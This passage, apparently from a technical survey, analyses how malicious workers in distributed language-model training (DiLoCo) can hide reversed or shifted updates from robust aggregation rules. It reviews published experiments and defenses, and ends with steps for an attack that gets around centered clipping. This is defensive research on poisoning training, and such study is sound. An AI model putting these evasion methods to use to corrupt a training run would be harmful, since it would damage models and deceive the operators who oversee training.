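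This would fit the theory that longer rounds make honest updates agree more. However, the runs also differ in other ways, such as the outer learning rate and the synchronization of separate layer groups, so the comparison can't confirm it. A proper test would vary only H. Douillard and colleagues write that a very small H makes outer gradients short and noisy, while a very large H lets workers drift apart. If so, the cosine should rise with H at first and then level off or fall.

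The negative cosine at the end of training needs a different explanation. If two workers start from the same model and optimizer state and draw independent examples from the same data, they have the same expected update μ, and the inner product of their actual updates averages ‖μ‖², which can't be negative. A lasting cosine of −0.1 therefore means that the workers' expected updates differ.

One possible cause is that Streaming DiLoCo never synchronizes the whole model at once, so two workers can end up on opposite sides of a valley in the loss. If both then move towards the bottom, their updates point in opposite directions. Each worker also keeps its own Adam state between rounds, which may also contribute. Whatever the cause, the late disagreement can't all be independent noise around a common update.

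### Why adding workers lowers the cosine

Khaled and colleagues kept each worker's batch size fixed when they added workers, so the individual gradients should not have become noisier. The number of other workers also doesn't affect the cosine between the updates of two workers that start from a given model. The fall in that cosine from 0.30 to 0.10 must therefore come from a change in the models that the workers start from.

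The likely reason is the noise left in the shared model after each round. In directions where the loss is steep, every worker removes this noise during the next round, which makes their updates more alike. With more workers, more of the noise averages out, so the workers have less of it to remove and their updates are less alike.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that each worker ends a round at the minimum plus independent noise with variance v. If the outer optimizer only averages the n workers, the shared model is off by an error with variance v/n. In the next round, each worker's update is this shared error minus the worker's own new noise, so the cosine is

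c = (v/n) / (v/n + v) = 1/(n + 1).

The original DiLoCo settings, Nesterov momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.7, overshoot in these directions. This multiplies the variance of the shared error by about 1.9, so the cosine becomes 1.9/(1.9 + n).

| Workers | Predicted, plain averaging | Predicted, Nesterov momentum | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

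The match is only rough, and the model leaves out the flat directions in which a language model makes much of its lasting progress. But the match suggests that part of the measured agreement comes from workers correcting the same error rather than learning the same things. A malicious update of equal length that reverses this correction doubles the error instead of removing it.

The cosine should fall faster if the operator splits a fixed total batch among more workers. Going from 8 to 64 workers would then multiply the noise variance in each update by eight. If the cosine is 0.1 with 8 workers, the noise formula gives 0.014 with 64, and s rises from 1.9 to 5.8 if all workers are honest. These two values come from the formula alone, and nobody has measured them.

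### What the cosines mean for an attacker

The table gives s and λ, computed from the measured cosines. Here λ is the length of the largest reversed average that passes the min-max test, divided by the length of the honest average. Both formulas assume that all updates are equally long. The formula for λ also assumes that every pair has the same cosine, but the formula for s needs only the average pairwise cosine.

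| Measurement | Cosine c | s for the measured number of workers | s if c held for 8 honest workers | λ if c held for 8 honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaled and colleagues, 2 workers | 0.30 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| Khaled and colleagues, 16 workers | 0.10 | 2.32 | 1.93 | 1.18 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, early | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.93 | 1.18 |
| Streaming DiLoCo, most of training | 0 | 1.00 | 2.65 | 2.00 |
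| Streaming DiLoCo, end | −0.10 | 1.11 | 5.07 | 4.74 |

The last two columns are hypothetical, and a cosine measured with two workers is a poor guide to a pool of eight. Even at the same cosine, s is larger with eight workers because more of their disagreement cancels out, making the average update shorter. The cosine is probably also lower with eight workers.

The bottom row shows that the conversion can be very misleading. The average pairwise cosine among eight updates can't go below −1/7, or about −0.14, because the sum of their unit vectors would then have a negative squared length. A value of −0.10 is unremarkable for two workers but would be close to the minimum for eight.

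For eight honest workers, the best estimate of the cosine is about 0.10 to 0.30, based on Khaled and colleagues' results for 2 and 16 workers. This gives an s of 1.3 to 1.9 and a λ of 0.4 to 1.2. Two malicious workers that see every honest update could therefore send a reversed average and still pass the min-max test. The lower cosines from Streaming DiLoCo would let them send a larger reversed average.

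These values are far outside the range in which the known rules guarantee the right direction. For two malicious workers among ten, the limits on s correspond to these minimum cosines:

| Rule | Largest safe s | Smallest safe cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Krum (variant with one more neighbour) | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Best conceivable rule | 1.73 | 0.14 |

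None of the measured cosines is close to 0.69. At a cosine of 0.10, even the best possible rule has no guarantee. The trimmed mean has none at that cosine even with only one malicious worker among 16, because s is 2.3 and the guarantee requires it to be below 1.48. An attack can still fail when there is no guarantee, but the operator can't rule out a reversal from these numbers.

### A near-zero cosine still allows progress

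These runs trained good models even though their updates were perpendicular to each other. With one billion parameters and H = 30, Streaming DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.48, compared with 2.49 for ordinary data-parallel training.

A small shared part is enough because it adds up over rounds. Suppose each update has length L and the cosine between two workers' updates is 0.01. The shared part of each update is then 0.1L long, but after 100 rounds it adds up to 10L. The noise in the average of the two workers' updates changes direction every round, so it adds up to only about 7L.

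This makes it easier to estimate how much room an attacker has than how much damage the attack would do. With eight honest workers, s is nearly the same at a cosine of 0 (2.65) as at 0.02 (2.45), and a reader can't tell the two cases apart on a plot. But at 0 the updates have no shared part to reverse, while at 0.02 the shared part accounts for about 14% of the average's squared length. At 0.10 it accounts for 47%, so reversing the average would clearly undo real progress. These fractions assume that all workers have the same expected update.

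Updates would probably agree less if workers had different data. The original DiLoCo model trained about as well on clustered text as on randomly divided text, but the cosines between updates may still have differed. Training can succeed with very little agreement in each round, as the example with a cosine of 0.01 shows.

### How the inner optimizer shapes the disagreement

In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) compared inner optimizers in runs with 8 to 96 workers. They trained models with 178 million and 512 million parameters on DCLM, a web-text dataset, at H = 30. They kept the total batch size fixed, so each worker's share shrank as they added workers.

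They measured the shape of the disagreement rather than cosines. For each optimizer, they saved a 178-million-parameter model after 75 rounds with 64 workers and repeatedly trained every worker from that state on new data. They then measured how unevenly the resulting noise was spread across directions (its anisotropy) in six of the weight matrices. An anisotropy of 0 means the noise is equally strong in every direction, whatever its total size.

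Two of the optimizers, SOAP and SPlus, first rotate each gradient into directions estimated from earlier gradients. SOAP then rescales the rotated entries much as Adam does, while SPlus keeps only their signs. The table shows results for 64 workers. The third column, calculated from the second, gives the effective share of directions that carry the noise. The last column compares the final loss with that of the same optimizer in data-parallel training.

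| Inner optimizer | Anisotropy after 1 step | Anisotropy after 30 steps | Effective share of directions after 30 steps | Increase in final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 35 | 11 | 0.8% | 11% |
| Muon | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8% | 8.5% |
| SOAP | 2.3 | 2.5 | 14% | 4.8% |
| SPlus | 0.43 | 2.4 | 15% | 3.1% |

AdamW's noise is concentrated in a small part of the available directions, and a shift hidden in the noisiest of them is dangerous because the loss curves sharply there. Belilovsky and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in the direction where one-step updates varied most. For AdamW with 64 workers, it was 460 to 730 times the average curvature in random directions, compared with 47 to 100 times for Muon and about 1.5 times for SPlus.

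Near a minimum, the damage from a shift of a given length is proportional to the curvature in its direction. An attacker's shift in the direction where honest AdamW workers disagree most could therefore raise the loss hundreds of times more than a random shift of the same length. "A Little Is Enough" and the inverse-standard-deviation version of min-max exploit this only partly, because they measure disagreement separately for each parameter and ignore correlations. All the workers in these runs were honest, so the runs did not test this prediction. The curvature measurements also cover single steps, and the direction may change over a full round. Still, the measurements suggest that a hidden shift can do much more damage in one run than in another with the same s.

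The number of local steps, H, also changes the shape of the noise. With SPlus, the anisotropy rose from 0.43 to 2.4 over 30 steps. If the noise in each step had stayed nearly even in all directions and successive steps had been uncorrelated, the summed noise would have stayed nearly even too, so at least one of these conditions did not hold. Correlated steps would also break the simple rule that noise grows like √H.

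Most of the increase in loss from adding AdamW workers appeared even without drift over local steps. When workers averaged their models after every step, going from data-parallel training to 64 workers raised the loss by 9.6%, from 2.880 to 3.157. When they averaged every 30 steps (H = 30), the increase was 11%. Each worker applies AdamW to its own noisy gradient, and the average of the results differs from what AdamW would produce from the average gradient.

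This difference is mostly random. With eight workers and H = 30, the systematic part of the average update's squared error (measured against data-parallel training) was about 7% as large as the random part for AdamW and 10% for Muon.

### Does Muon make workers agree more?

Belilovsky and colleagues describe an earlier method, MuLoCo, which uses Muon as DiLoCo's inner optimizer. Its inventors found that Muon's pseudo-gradients keep a more consistent direction as the number of workers grows. They attribute the misalignment under other optimizers to a few very strong directions in each worker's weight-matrix updates, whose strengths Muon evens out. If Muon does raise the cosine, it lowers s and leaves an attacker less room to hide.

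The 2026 results support part of this account. Muon's noise is much more even than AdamW's, and its loss at H = 30 rises less as workers are added. But when workers averaged after every step, Muon did worse than AdamW, with a loss of 3.417 against 3.157 at 64 workers. Those runs also used no outer momentum, so the change in H may not explain the result. Muon's advantage evidently depends on the rest of the setup, and comparing losses can't replace measuring cosines.

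IsoLoCo, a 2026 method that treats DiLoCo's outer step as a form of model merging, also evens out the main directions of each weight matrix. It does this after the aggregator averages the updates, so it doesn't bring that round's updates closer together. Its effect on final loss is therefore weak evidence of how much room an attacker has to hide among them.

### What compression does to the spread

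Rounding each value to fewer bits barely changes the spread. Streaming DiLoCo can send outer gradients in a four-bit format with one sign bit and three exponent bits, so the nonzero values are powers of two. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of model quality from this. By a rough calculation, rounding to the nearest power of two adds an error whose squared length is about 4% of the update's. With eight honest workers and a cosine of 0.10, this raises s by about 1%.

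Sparsification has a much larger effect, because each worker sends only some of its entries and the aggregator treats the rest as zero. If each worker keeps a random 1% of its entries, two workers overlap in only 0.01% of all entries, which reduces the cosine between their updates from 0.10 to 0.001.

Top-k sparsification keeps only the k largest entries. If the entries are normally distributed with equal variance, keeping the largest 1% reduces the cosine from 0.10 to about 0.009. With eight honest workers, s rises from 1.9 to about 2.5 and λ from 1.2 to 1.9. The effect would be smaller if every worker's largest changes were in the same parameters, and it would disappear if all workers used the same random selection.

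Per-parameter rules such as the median and trimmed mean can discard honest updates even without an attacker. If eight workers each send values for a different random 1% of the parameters, about 7.7% of the parameters receive at least one nonzero value, and about 97% of those receive only one. For these parameters, the other seven values are zero, so the median is zero, and the trimmed mean discards the only value that would move the parameter.

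Checks on the distance between updates also become less informative. Nearly perpendicular updates of length L are all about 1.4L apart, whichever parameters they change. A malicious worker can therefore change only the 1% of parameters where changes do the most harm and still send an update that is no further from the honest updates than they are from one another.

Douillard and colleagues tested both kinds of sparsification on a model with 500 million parameters. Setting values to zero hurt training, and random selection hurt it more than top-k did. This is consistent with random selections overlapping less, but the tests measured model quality, not the spread of updates.

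Top-k methods often use error feedback, in which each worker stores the values it didn't send and adds them to its next update. A value that accumulates over several rounds before being sent is more reliable, much as it would be with more local steps. But workers may send the same parameter in different rounds, so their messages can still be nearly perpendicular in each round even when their totals agree over time.

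DeMo, another compression method, uses a discrete cosine transform to express the values as a sum of waves, then sends only the fast-moving components. The standard transform preserves lengths and angles, so sparsification affects s in the same way. But after the aggregator reverses the transform, the updates are no longer exactly zero for most parameters. A per-parameter median would then move the model again, though the workers' updates would agree no more than before.

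DeMo's workers also receive each other's individual messages, not just the sum. A malicious worker can therefore measure the actual spread in each round instead of estimating it from its own training.

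## What happened when these attacks were tried on accumulated updates?

The few experiments on accumulated updates fit the theory that local steps weaken hidden attacks, but they don't prove it. In one, models under attack became more accurate as the number of local steps H grew, though each message also covered more data. In another, the min-max attack did little harm to updates from five passes over the workers' data, but the small number of workers could explain this just as well. Two papers from 2026 tested the same attacks on messages that workers send after every step. None of the four studies used DiLoCo's combination of AdamW, rounds of up to 500 steps and outer momentum.

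### Accuracy rose with H, but so did the amount of data

In *Tackling Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) varied H from 5 to 35 to test their theorem that local steps reduce the damage from malicious workers. The workers ("clients" in federated learning) sent updates truly accumulated over local steps of plain SGD.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
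| Clients | 150 | 150 |
| Malicious clients | 30 | 15 in the text, 30 in the list of settings |
| Clients drawn per round | 26 | 29 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,500 |
| Data | Different for each client | Spread evenly |
| Inner learning rate | 1/H | 1/H |
| Outer learning rate | 1 | 0.25 |

The aggregator first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours and then took the trimmed mean. The malicious clients used inner-product manipulation, "A Little Is Enough" or one of two simpler attacks. In sign flipping, they send the negative of an honest update. In the mimic attack, they all copy one honest client, so that its data get too much weight.

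Models under the stronger attacks became more accurate as H grew. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list their values or specify which attacks were stronger.

The experiment used a learning rate of η = 1/H, so the learning rates in a round always add up to 1 and the shared part of an update stays about the same length. The noise in an update has a length of η√H·σ = σ/√H, which falls from 0.45σ at H = 5 to 0.17σ at H = 35. More local steps therefore reduced both the absolute spread and the spread-to-mean ratio s. In a DiLoCo run with a fixed learning rate, more local steps would lower s but raise the absolute spread, and we can't tell from this experiment how an attack would fare then.

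Over the same number of rounds, each client also computes seven times as many gradients at H = 35 as at H = 5. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation, which can help even without an attack. A comparison at equal computation would use 500 rounds at H = 5 and 71 rounds at H = 35. With η = 1/H, the learning rates summed over all steps would be only a seventh as large in the shorter run, so it might do worse even if the attacker had less room to hide.

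The FEMNIST runs probably don't meet the theorem's conditions. With an outer learning rate of 1, the theorem covers η = 1/H only if the smoothness constant L is at most 1/36, and neural networks usually have a much larger L. The experiment is therefore mild evidence that the predicted trend also holds when those conditions aren't met.

Random sampling adds a complication that DiLoCo doesn't have. The paper's formula gives a recommended sample size of 26 clients per round when 15 of the 150 are malicious, but 57 when 30 are. With 30 malicious clients and samples of 26, there is a roughly 6% chance that malicious clients make up at least half of the sample in one or more of the 500 rounds. No aggregation rule can protect such a round, whatever the value of H.

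### Why min-max did little harm in a small pool

Zheng and colleagues tested min-max on longer rounds. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and drew ten at random each round. Each client trained for five passes over its data in batches of 32, with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9. On Purchase, each client had 500 examples, so H was about 80. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, each had 1,128 examples, so H was about 180.

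Min-max did little damage on either task, even though the attacker saw the honest updates and the aggregator took a plain average. On Purchase, λ (the length of the reversed average relative to the honest one) moved between −1 and 2. When Zheng and colleagues set λ by hand, they found that it had to exceed 2 to do serious harm.

This threshold follows from the plain average, which equals (0.8 − 0.2λ) times the honest average when two of the ten clients are malicious. Setting λ = 2 therefore slows training but doesn't reverse it.

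Zheng and colleagues attribute the small λ to training over several epochs. However, the size of the pool imposes the same limit. If honest updates are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the min-max formula for G honest workers reduces to

λ = √(G + 1) − 1.

For eight honest workers this gives 2, and for 80 it gives 8. The value exceeds this limit only if honest updates point partly against each other or differ in length. The limit is therefore the same for single-step gradients from eight honest workers as for their updates after 80 local steps. The observed range of −1 to 2 runs from identical to perpendicular updates, so λ near 2 in some rounds suggests that the honest workers hardly agreed, even after 80 steps.

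The clients' small datasets may partly explain this. A client that trains on the same 500 examples five times takes 80 steps but gets only about 16 batches of new data. The random differences between its examples and those of other clients recur in every pass, so they accumulate like heterogeneity instead of averaging out. A DiLoCo worker that trains on new text at every step averages out more noise over the same H.

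Plain averaging is also a poor test of an attack that hides among honest updates, because it dilutes a malicious update that Krum might output in full. Zheng and colleagues treat plain averaging as the easiest target and conclude that min-max is ineffective "even if the server applies no defense", but the attack's weak effect there is little evidence of how it would have affected a robust rule.

### Larger reversals against robust rules

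Zheng and colleagues then stopped trying to hide the attack and sent reversed averages with a fixed λ of 3, 4 or 5. The table shows the accuracy on Purchase, again with updates from about 80 local steps. The second column assumes exactly two malicious clients in each round.

| λ | Honest average left after plain averaging | Plain average | MultiKrum | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
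| No attack | 100% | 85.5% | 81.7% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 62.3% | 26.3% | 48.6% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 0% | 18.4% | 27.5% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| 5 | −20% | 0.4% | 14.3% | 37.6% | 52.1% |

With the plain average, the results roughly match the arithmetic. The model keeps most of its accuracy at λ = 3, loses most of it at λ = 4 and does no better than guessing at λ = 5. It still learns a little at λ = 4, perhaps because 36% of rounds include fewer than two malicious clients and make progress.

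MultiKrum and the median do worse than plain averaging at λ = 3. Zheng and colleagues explain that robust rules also remove parts of the honest updates, which does more harm than a mild attack. At λ = 5, the trimmed mean and the median do clearly better than plain averaging, but they still lose 33 and 48 percentage points, respectively.

Results on the other tasks at λ = 5 were just as uneven. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging and all three robust rules ended with accuracy between 10.0% and 11.3%, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. On EMNIST, the trimmed mean reached 48.3% and MultiKrum only 2.2%. On FEMNIST, MultiKrum did better than the trimmed mean, at 38.8% against 23.2%, and the median reached 49.1%.

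These updates are not well hidden. With eight honest workers whose updates are equally long and perpendicular, the λ = 5 update is 1.8 times as long as an honest one and lies 2.3 honest spreads from the honest average, whereas min-max would stop at 1.1. The λ = 5 update stands out even more if the honest updates agree more. The λ = 3 update is harder to spot, at 1.5 spreads and almost the same length as an honest one.

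Random sampling probably helped the attacker again. About 32% of rounds include three or more malicious clients, and 2.5% include at least five out of ten. If MultiKrum keeps eight of the ten updates, it must accept at least one malicious update whenever there are three or more. A DiLoCo pool with two malicious workers would have exactly two in every round.

The results show that accumulating 80 steps doesn't by itself protect a robust rule against a strong reversal. Zheng and colleagues didn't vary H, so we can't tell whether 80 steps are better or worse than one.

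### Momentum reduces noise without local steps

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) tested attacks on momentum instead of accumulated updates. After every step, each worker sends a running average that weights the new gradient by 0.1 and the old average by 0.9. The aggregator combines these averages with a robust rule and applies Muon's rescaling to the result. The workers receive a new shared model after every step, so they never train separate models.

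The experiment is still relevant to accumulated updates, because accumulating updates averages out noise, as a running average of gradients does. When each new gradient has weight α, the variance of the noise in the running average settles at α/(2 − α) times that of a single gradient. For α = 0.1 this is 1/19, the same reduction as averaging 19 separate gradients.

Before Muon's rescaling, momentum also leaves the same room for a constant hidden shift as accumulating 19 steps does. Suppose an attacker shifts the aggregate by one noise-sized spread in each of T messages, each with unit learning rate. Without momentum, the spread is σ and the total shift is Tσ. Momentum reduces the spread to σ/√19 and the total shift to Tσ/√19. Accumulating 19 steps per message gives T/19 messages with a spread of √19·σ each, for the same total of Tσ/√19. Neither momentum nor accumulation reduces heterogeneity.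 The convergence bounds of Malinovsky and colleagues likewise contain a noise term that shrinks with √α and a heterogeneity term that doesn't.

In their main tests, five of 25 workers were malicious, and the honest workers held very uneven mixes of the CIFAR-10 classes. The aggregator averaged the messages in pairs and then took an approximate geometric median. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, when the aggregator passed on only the sign of each entry.

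| Attack | Accuracy with sign updates |
|---|---|
| None | 54.3% |
| A Little Is Enough | 43.3% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 47.2% |
| Mimic | 49.0% |
| Adaptive attack | 41.3% |

Muon did much better, scoring 88.0% without an attack, 84.3% under mimic and 74.0% under the adaptive attack. Part of its advantage comes from training this network better. In a fairer comparison, Malinovsky and colleagues continued training from the same model with either Muon or a simpler rescaling that gives each parameter block's update a fixed length. Muon lost 1.9 percentage points less to a strong sign-flipping attack (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.3). The difference under another attack was too small to be clear.

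Muon and the simpler methods that fix the size of each step also remove one effect of a reversed average. If the malicious messages only shorten the aggregate, rescaling restores its length and training continues at normal speed. DiLoCo's outer optimizer doesn't rescale the aggregate, so a shorter one moves the model less.

Accuracy under attack depended heavily on how much the workers' data differed. With eight malicious workers among 25, Muon's accuracy under inner-product manipulation was 69.1% when the data were most uneven, 86.9% with a milder imbalance and 90.1% when the data were nearly even. The noise calculation suggests this pattern, because momentum had already removed much of the sampling noise, and most of the remaining spread that could hide an attack came from differences in data. Uneven data can also lower accuracy without an attack, though, so the attack may not account for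 the whole gap.

Malinovsky and colleagues also tested four attacks while training a 38-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. Muon reached a lower perplexity than ordinary or normalised SGD. This is the only language-model test in the four papers, but the attacks again targeted momentum that workers sent after every step.

Their results show why later tests should include both mild and strong attacks. Under the milder attacks, averaging the messages did as well as the geometric median or better. Malinovsky and colleagues then let the attacker try four candidate messages on the geometric median before choosing one. This attack cut accuracy from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median. The mild attacks alone would have made the geometric median seem unnecessary, while testing only the stronger attack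 would have hidden the cases where averaging did as well or better.

### A lone attacker needs only the shared model

*XFED* compares several attacks with a new one in which malicious workers don't communicate with each other. Workers take one local step per round on every dataset, so each trained model they send contains the effect of a single gradient. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points when 20% of workers are malicious. With plain averaging and no attack, the models reached 74.8% accuracy on Purchase and 86.5% on CIFAR-10.

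| Task and rule | A Little Is Enough | Min-max | Min-sum | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, plain average | 7.7 | 35.4 | 22.0 | 67.5 |
| Purchase, median | 14.9 | 35.5 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 14.8 | 36.1 | 33.2 | 43.4 |
| Purchase, MultiKrum | 13.6 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10, plain average | 38.9 | 22.1 | 23.6 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 18.8 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 26.1 |
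| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 38.6 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-10, MultiKrum | 22.4 | 20.6 | 18.2 | 21.9 |

Min-max reduced accuracy under plain averaging by 35.4 points on Purchase with one local step, but did little damage in the test by Zheng and colleagues with about 80 local steps. The larger pool of updates available to the attack in *XFED* could explain this difference even if local steps offered no protection. Min-max used the updates of 20 malicious workers there. If it pushed against their average, the formula allows a λ of up to 3.6, which leaves only 8% of the shared direction after plain averaging, compared with 40% at λ = 2.

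The new attack matters for DiLoCo because a single malicious worker can carry it out, which isn't possible with min-max. The attacker uses the changes in the shared model between rounds, which every worker can see. For each parameter, it takes the median of past changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector sets the size of the shift.

For a rough estimate of what this would do with accumulated updates, suppose eight workers send updates of length L with a pairwise cosine of 0.10, and the aggregator has so far taken plain averages without outer momentum.

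1. The shared model moves by about 0.46L per round.
2. If each parameter's changes vary normally around zero, the attacker's estimate is about 2.7 times as long as this, or 1.24L.
3. Shifting its own honest update backwards by 1.24L turns it into −0.24 times that update.
4. This message lies about 1.05L from each of the other workers' updates, which lie 1.34L from one another.

If the aggregator switched to Krum, it would select this message, and the model would take a small, noisy step backwards. Nobody has tested this, and outer momentum would change the estimate because it carries updates from earlier rounds into each step of the shared model. The calculation also assumes that the attack reverses the worker's update. The formulas in *XFED* instead reverse the worker's trained model, although the text calls it an update. Reversing the trained model would push all weights towards zero.

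### An experiment on DiLoCo itself

A direct test would attack DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients and vary only H, keeping the number of training tokens the same in every run. For example, ten workers, two of them malicious, could each take 64,000 steps, the same number as in the original DiLoCo experiment. There would be 64,000 rounds at H = 1, 640 at H = 100 and 128 at H = 500. All workers would take part in every round to keep the malicious share fixed.

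A second set of runs would separate the effect of local training from that of averaging more data. Each worker would compute one gradient from H batches at the shared model instead of taking H steps. The messages would cover as much data as before, over the same number of rounds, but the workers' models couldn't drift apart. The operator should tune the learning rates for each setting without an attack, then keep them when the attack is added. Another version with η proportional to 1/H would help connect the results to the theorem.

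Each attack needs separate tuning for every H and aggregation rule. Otherwise, an attack tuned at H = 1 may fail at H = 500 only because its strength is wrong for that H. The attacks should include "A Little Is Enough" both with its usual constant push and with a push against the honest average in every parameter. Tuning should use different random seeds from the final runs. The attacker could see all honest updates in half of the runs and only the results of its own two workers in the other half.

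The final loss alone would not show why an attack succeeded or failed. In every round, the experimenters should also record:

- the absolute honest spread and the ratio s
- the pairwise cosine between honest updates
- the distance of each malicious update from the honest average, measured in spreads
- the cosine between the aggregator's output and the honest average.

They should compare each final loss with that of an unattacked run with the same H and rule, because robust rules can reduce accuracy even when everyone is honest. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, MultiKrum lowered accuracy on Purchase by 3.8 points without any attack.

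A version of the experiment that uses less compute could start from a few saved models and run a single round at each H. The experimenters would then add malicious updates and apply every aggregation rule to the same set of messages. This would show how s changes with H and whether a reversal gets past the aggregation rules, but not how much damage a constant push does as it builds up through the outer momentum. Measuring that damage needs full training runs, perhaps with a model of 35 million parameters, the smallest size in the Streaming DiLoCo measurements.

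If the damage falls along with s, and equally in both sets of runs, then averaging more data is what limits the attacker, and large batches would protect training as well as rare synchronization does. If local steps lead to more damage than large batches, that would point to drift between the workers or to their separate AdamW states. If the damage grows with H even though s falls, the size of each accepted update would matter more than how well it blends in with honest updates.

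## Can the aggregator leave less room for hidden attacks?

An aggregator can leave much less room for attacks that hide in sampling noise, mainly by tracking each worker's updates over many rounds. Attacks that hide in the differences between workers' data are harder to stop, because a malicious worker can send exactly what an honest worker with unusual data would send. The aggregator can test updates on data instead of comparing them with one another, but a small shift can pass such a test and still do harm over time.

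### Why one round is not enough

Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean all ignore who sent which message. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that any method of this kind keeps an error that further training can't remove. Their proof compares two training problems with a single parameter x:

1. All workers are honest. A worker's gradient is usually μx, but in a small share p of batches it is μx − σ/√p. These rare batches move the best value of x from 0 to σ√p/μ.
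2. Every honest gradient is exactly μx, so the best value of x is 0. In each round, malicious workers send as many of the rare values as chance would have produced in the other problem.

The aggregator receives the same messages in both problems, so its output must be wrong for at least one of them. The resulting loss is on the order of δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of participants that are malicious.

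The theorem requires at least 24 malicious workers for 128 rounds, but the argument also works in a small pool. Suppose ten workers each draw the rare value with probability 1/30 in each round. In about 62% of 128-round runs, no more than two workers draw it in any round, so two malicious workers could imitate the whole run.

Long rounds reduce this error. If each message averages H batches, the rare batches have to be H times rarer to affect the same share of messages. The best values of x in the two problems are then √H times closer together, and the unavoidable loss is H times smaller.

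An aggregator that records who sent each message can tell the two problems apart, because in one the rare values come from different workers over time, while in the other they always come from the same workers. This only works if the malicious workers keep their identities. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which is easy in a DiLoCo pool with a fixed list of members.

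### Adding up each worker's messages

Allen-Zhu and colleagues use this record in their method, SafeguardSGD. The aggregator adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds and finds a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half the workers. It removes every worker whose sum is too far from that one, then averages the gradients of the rest. Under the hidden shift of 0.3 standard deviations that left Krum and both medians at 21% to 22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, SafeguardSGD reached about 92%, as good as training without an attack.

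The method also changes how much H matters. Over N local steps, the noise in one worker's sum has a typical length of √N·ησ, regardless of how many messages those steps are split into. Suppose the aggregator removes any worker whose sum is off by more than twice this length. The table shows the total shift, in units of ησ, that a malicious worker can add to its messages over 64,000 local steps if noise is the only source of disagreement.

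| What the aggregator checks | H = 1, 64,000 rounds | H = 500, 128 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each message is within one spread of the average | 64,000 | about 2,900 |
| Each worker's sum is within twice the typical noise | 506 | 506 |

Long rounds help a rule that checks one round at a time, but checking sums across rounds protects better with either schedule. The second row assumes a single window for the whole run. With shorter windows, the attacker can start again after each reset.

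Detection takes more training steps when rounds are long, though. A worker that shifts every message by 0.3 spreads crosses the limit after about 45 rounds, which is 45 steps at H = 1 but 22,500 steps at H = 500, about a third of the run. The limits also have to be chosen, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose theirs by first running the task on an honest worker, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model.

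An attacker that knows the limits can stay just below them. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this with malicious workers that reversed their gradients and scaled them by 0.6. The aggregator caught none of them, but accuracy fell only to 89.3%. At a scale of 0.7, it caught some of them and accuracy recovered. The attack did more damage on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes. Accuracy there was 60%, compared with 68% under the hidden shift. If the workers hold different data, their honest sums drift apart in proportion to the number of steps, so the limits must be looser, which gives the attacker more room.

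### Worker momentum and centered clipping

Worker momentum uses past gradients without removing any worker. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, as in the tests by Malinovsky and colleagues. Each new average keeps a share β of the previous one, often 0.9, and takes the rest from the new gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) bases its convergence proof on the fact that honest workers' averages move closer together during training. A malicious shift in a constant direction doesn't average out, so it becomes easier to see. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with worker momentum converges when all workers draw on the same data, provided that the learning rate and the weight of each new gradient, 1 − β, both shrink roughly as 1/√T for a run of T steps.

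The workers have to do this averaging before they send anything. DiLoCo's outer momentum comes after aggregation, so it leaves the spread between messages unchanged.

Karimireddy and colleagues combine worker momentum with a new rule, centered clipping, because medians and Krum, which favor typical messages and ignore rare ones, can fail even when every worker is honest. In one test, 16 honest workers trained on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before, with one image per batch. With the median-based rules and Krum, the model learned only the two most common classes, which made up 75% of the data. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language tasks often produce similarly skewed gradients. Long rounds should reduce this problem, since each message then covers many batches.

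Centered clipping starts from the previous round's output v. It takes the difference between each message and v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ, and adds the average of the results to v:

new output = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

The b malicious workers can together contribute a vector of length at most bτ/n, however extreme their messages are. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, worker momentum generally improved every aggregation rule. Eleven of the workers were malicious in the tests of inner-product manipulation, and five were in the tests of other attacks. Centered clipping did best and came close to the accuracy reached without an attack.

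Its guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers a malicious share of at most 10%, and the bound on the squared error contains a constant of 4,000. Farhadkhani and colleagues also object that choosing τ requires knowing the noise level in advance.

### Shifting at right angles to the momentum

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, showed how to get around centered clipping. Clipping limits a message's distance from v but ignores its direction, and the attacker can work out v from the change in the shared model and the learning rate. The attack has three steps:

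1. Take a fixed vector, such as one with 1 for every parameter, and remove the part that points along v. What remains is at right angles to v.
2. Scale this vector to a length below τ.
3. Add it to v and send the result.

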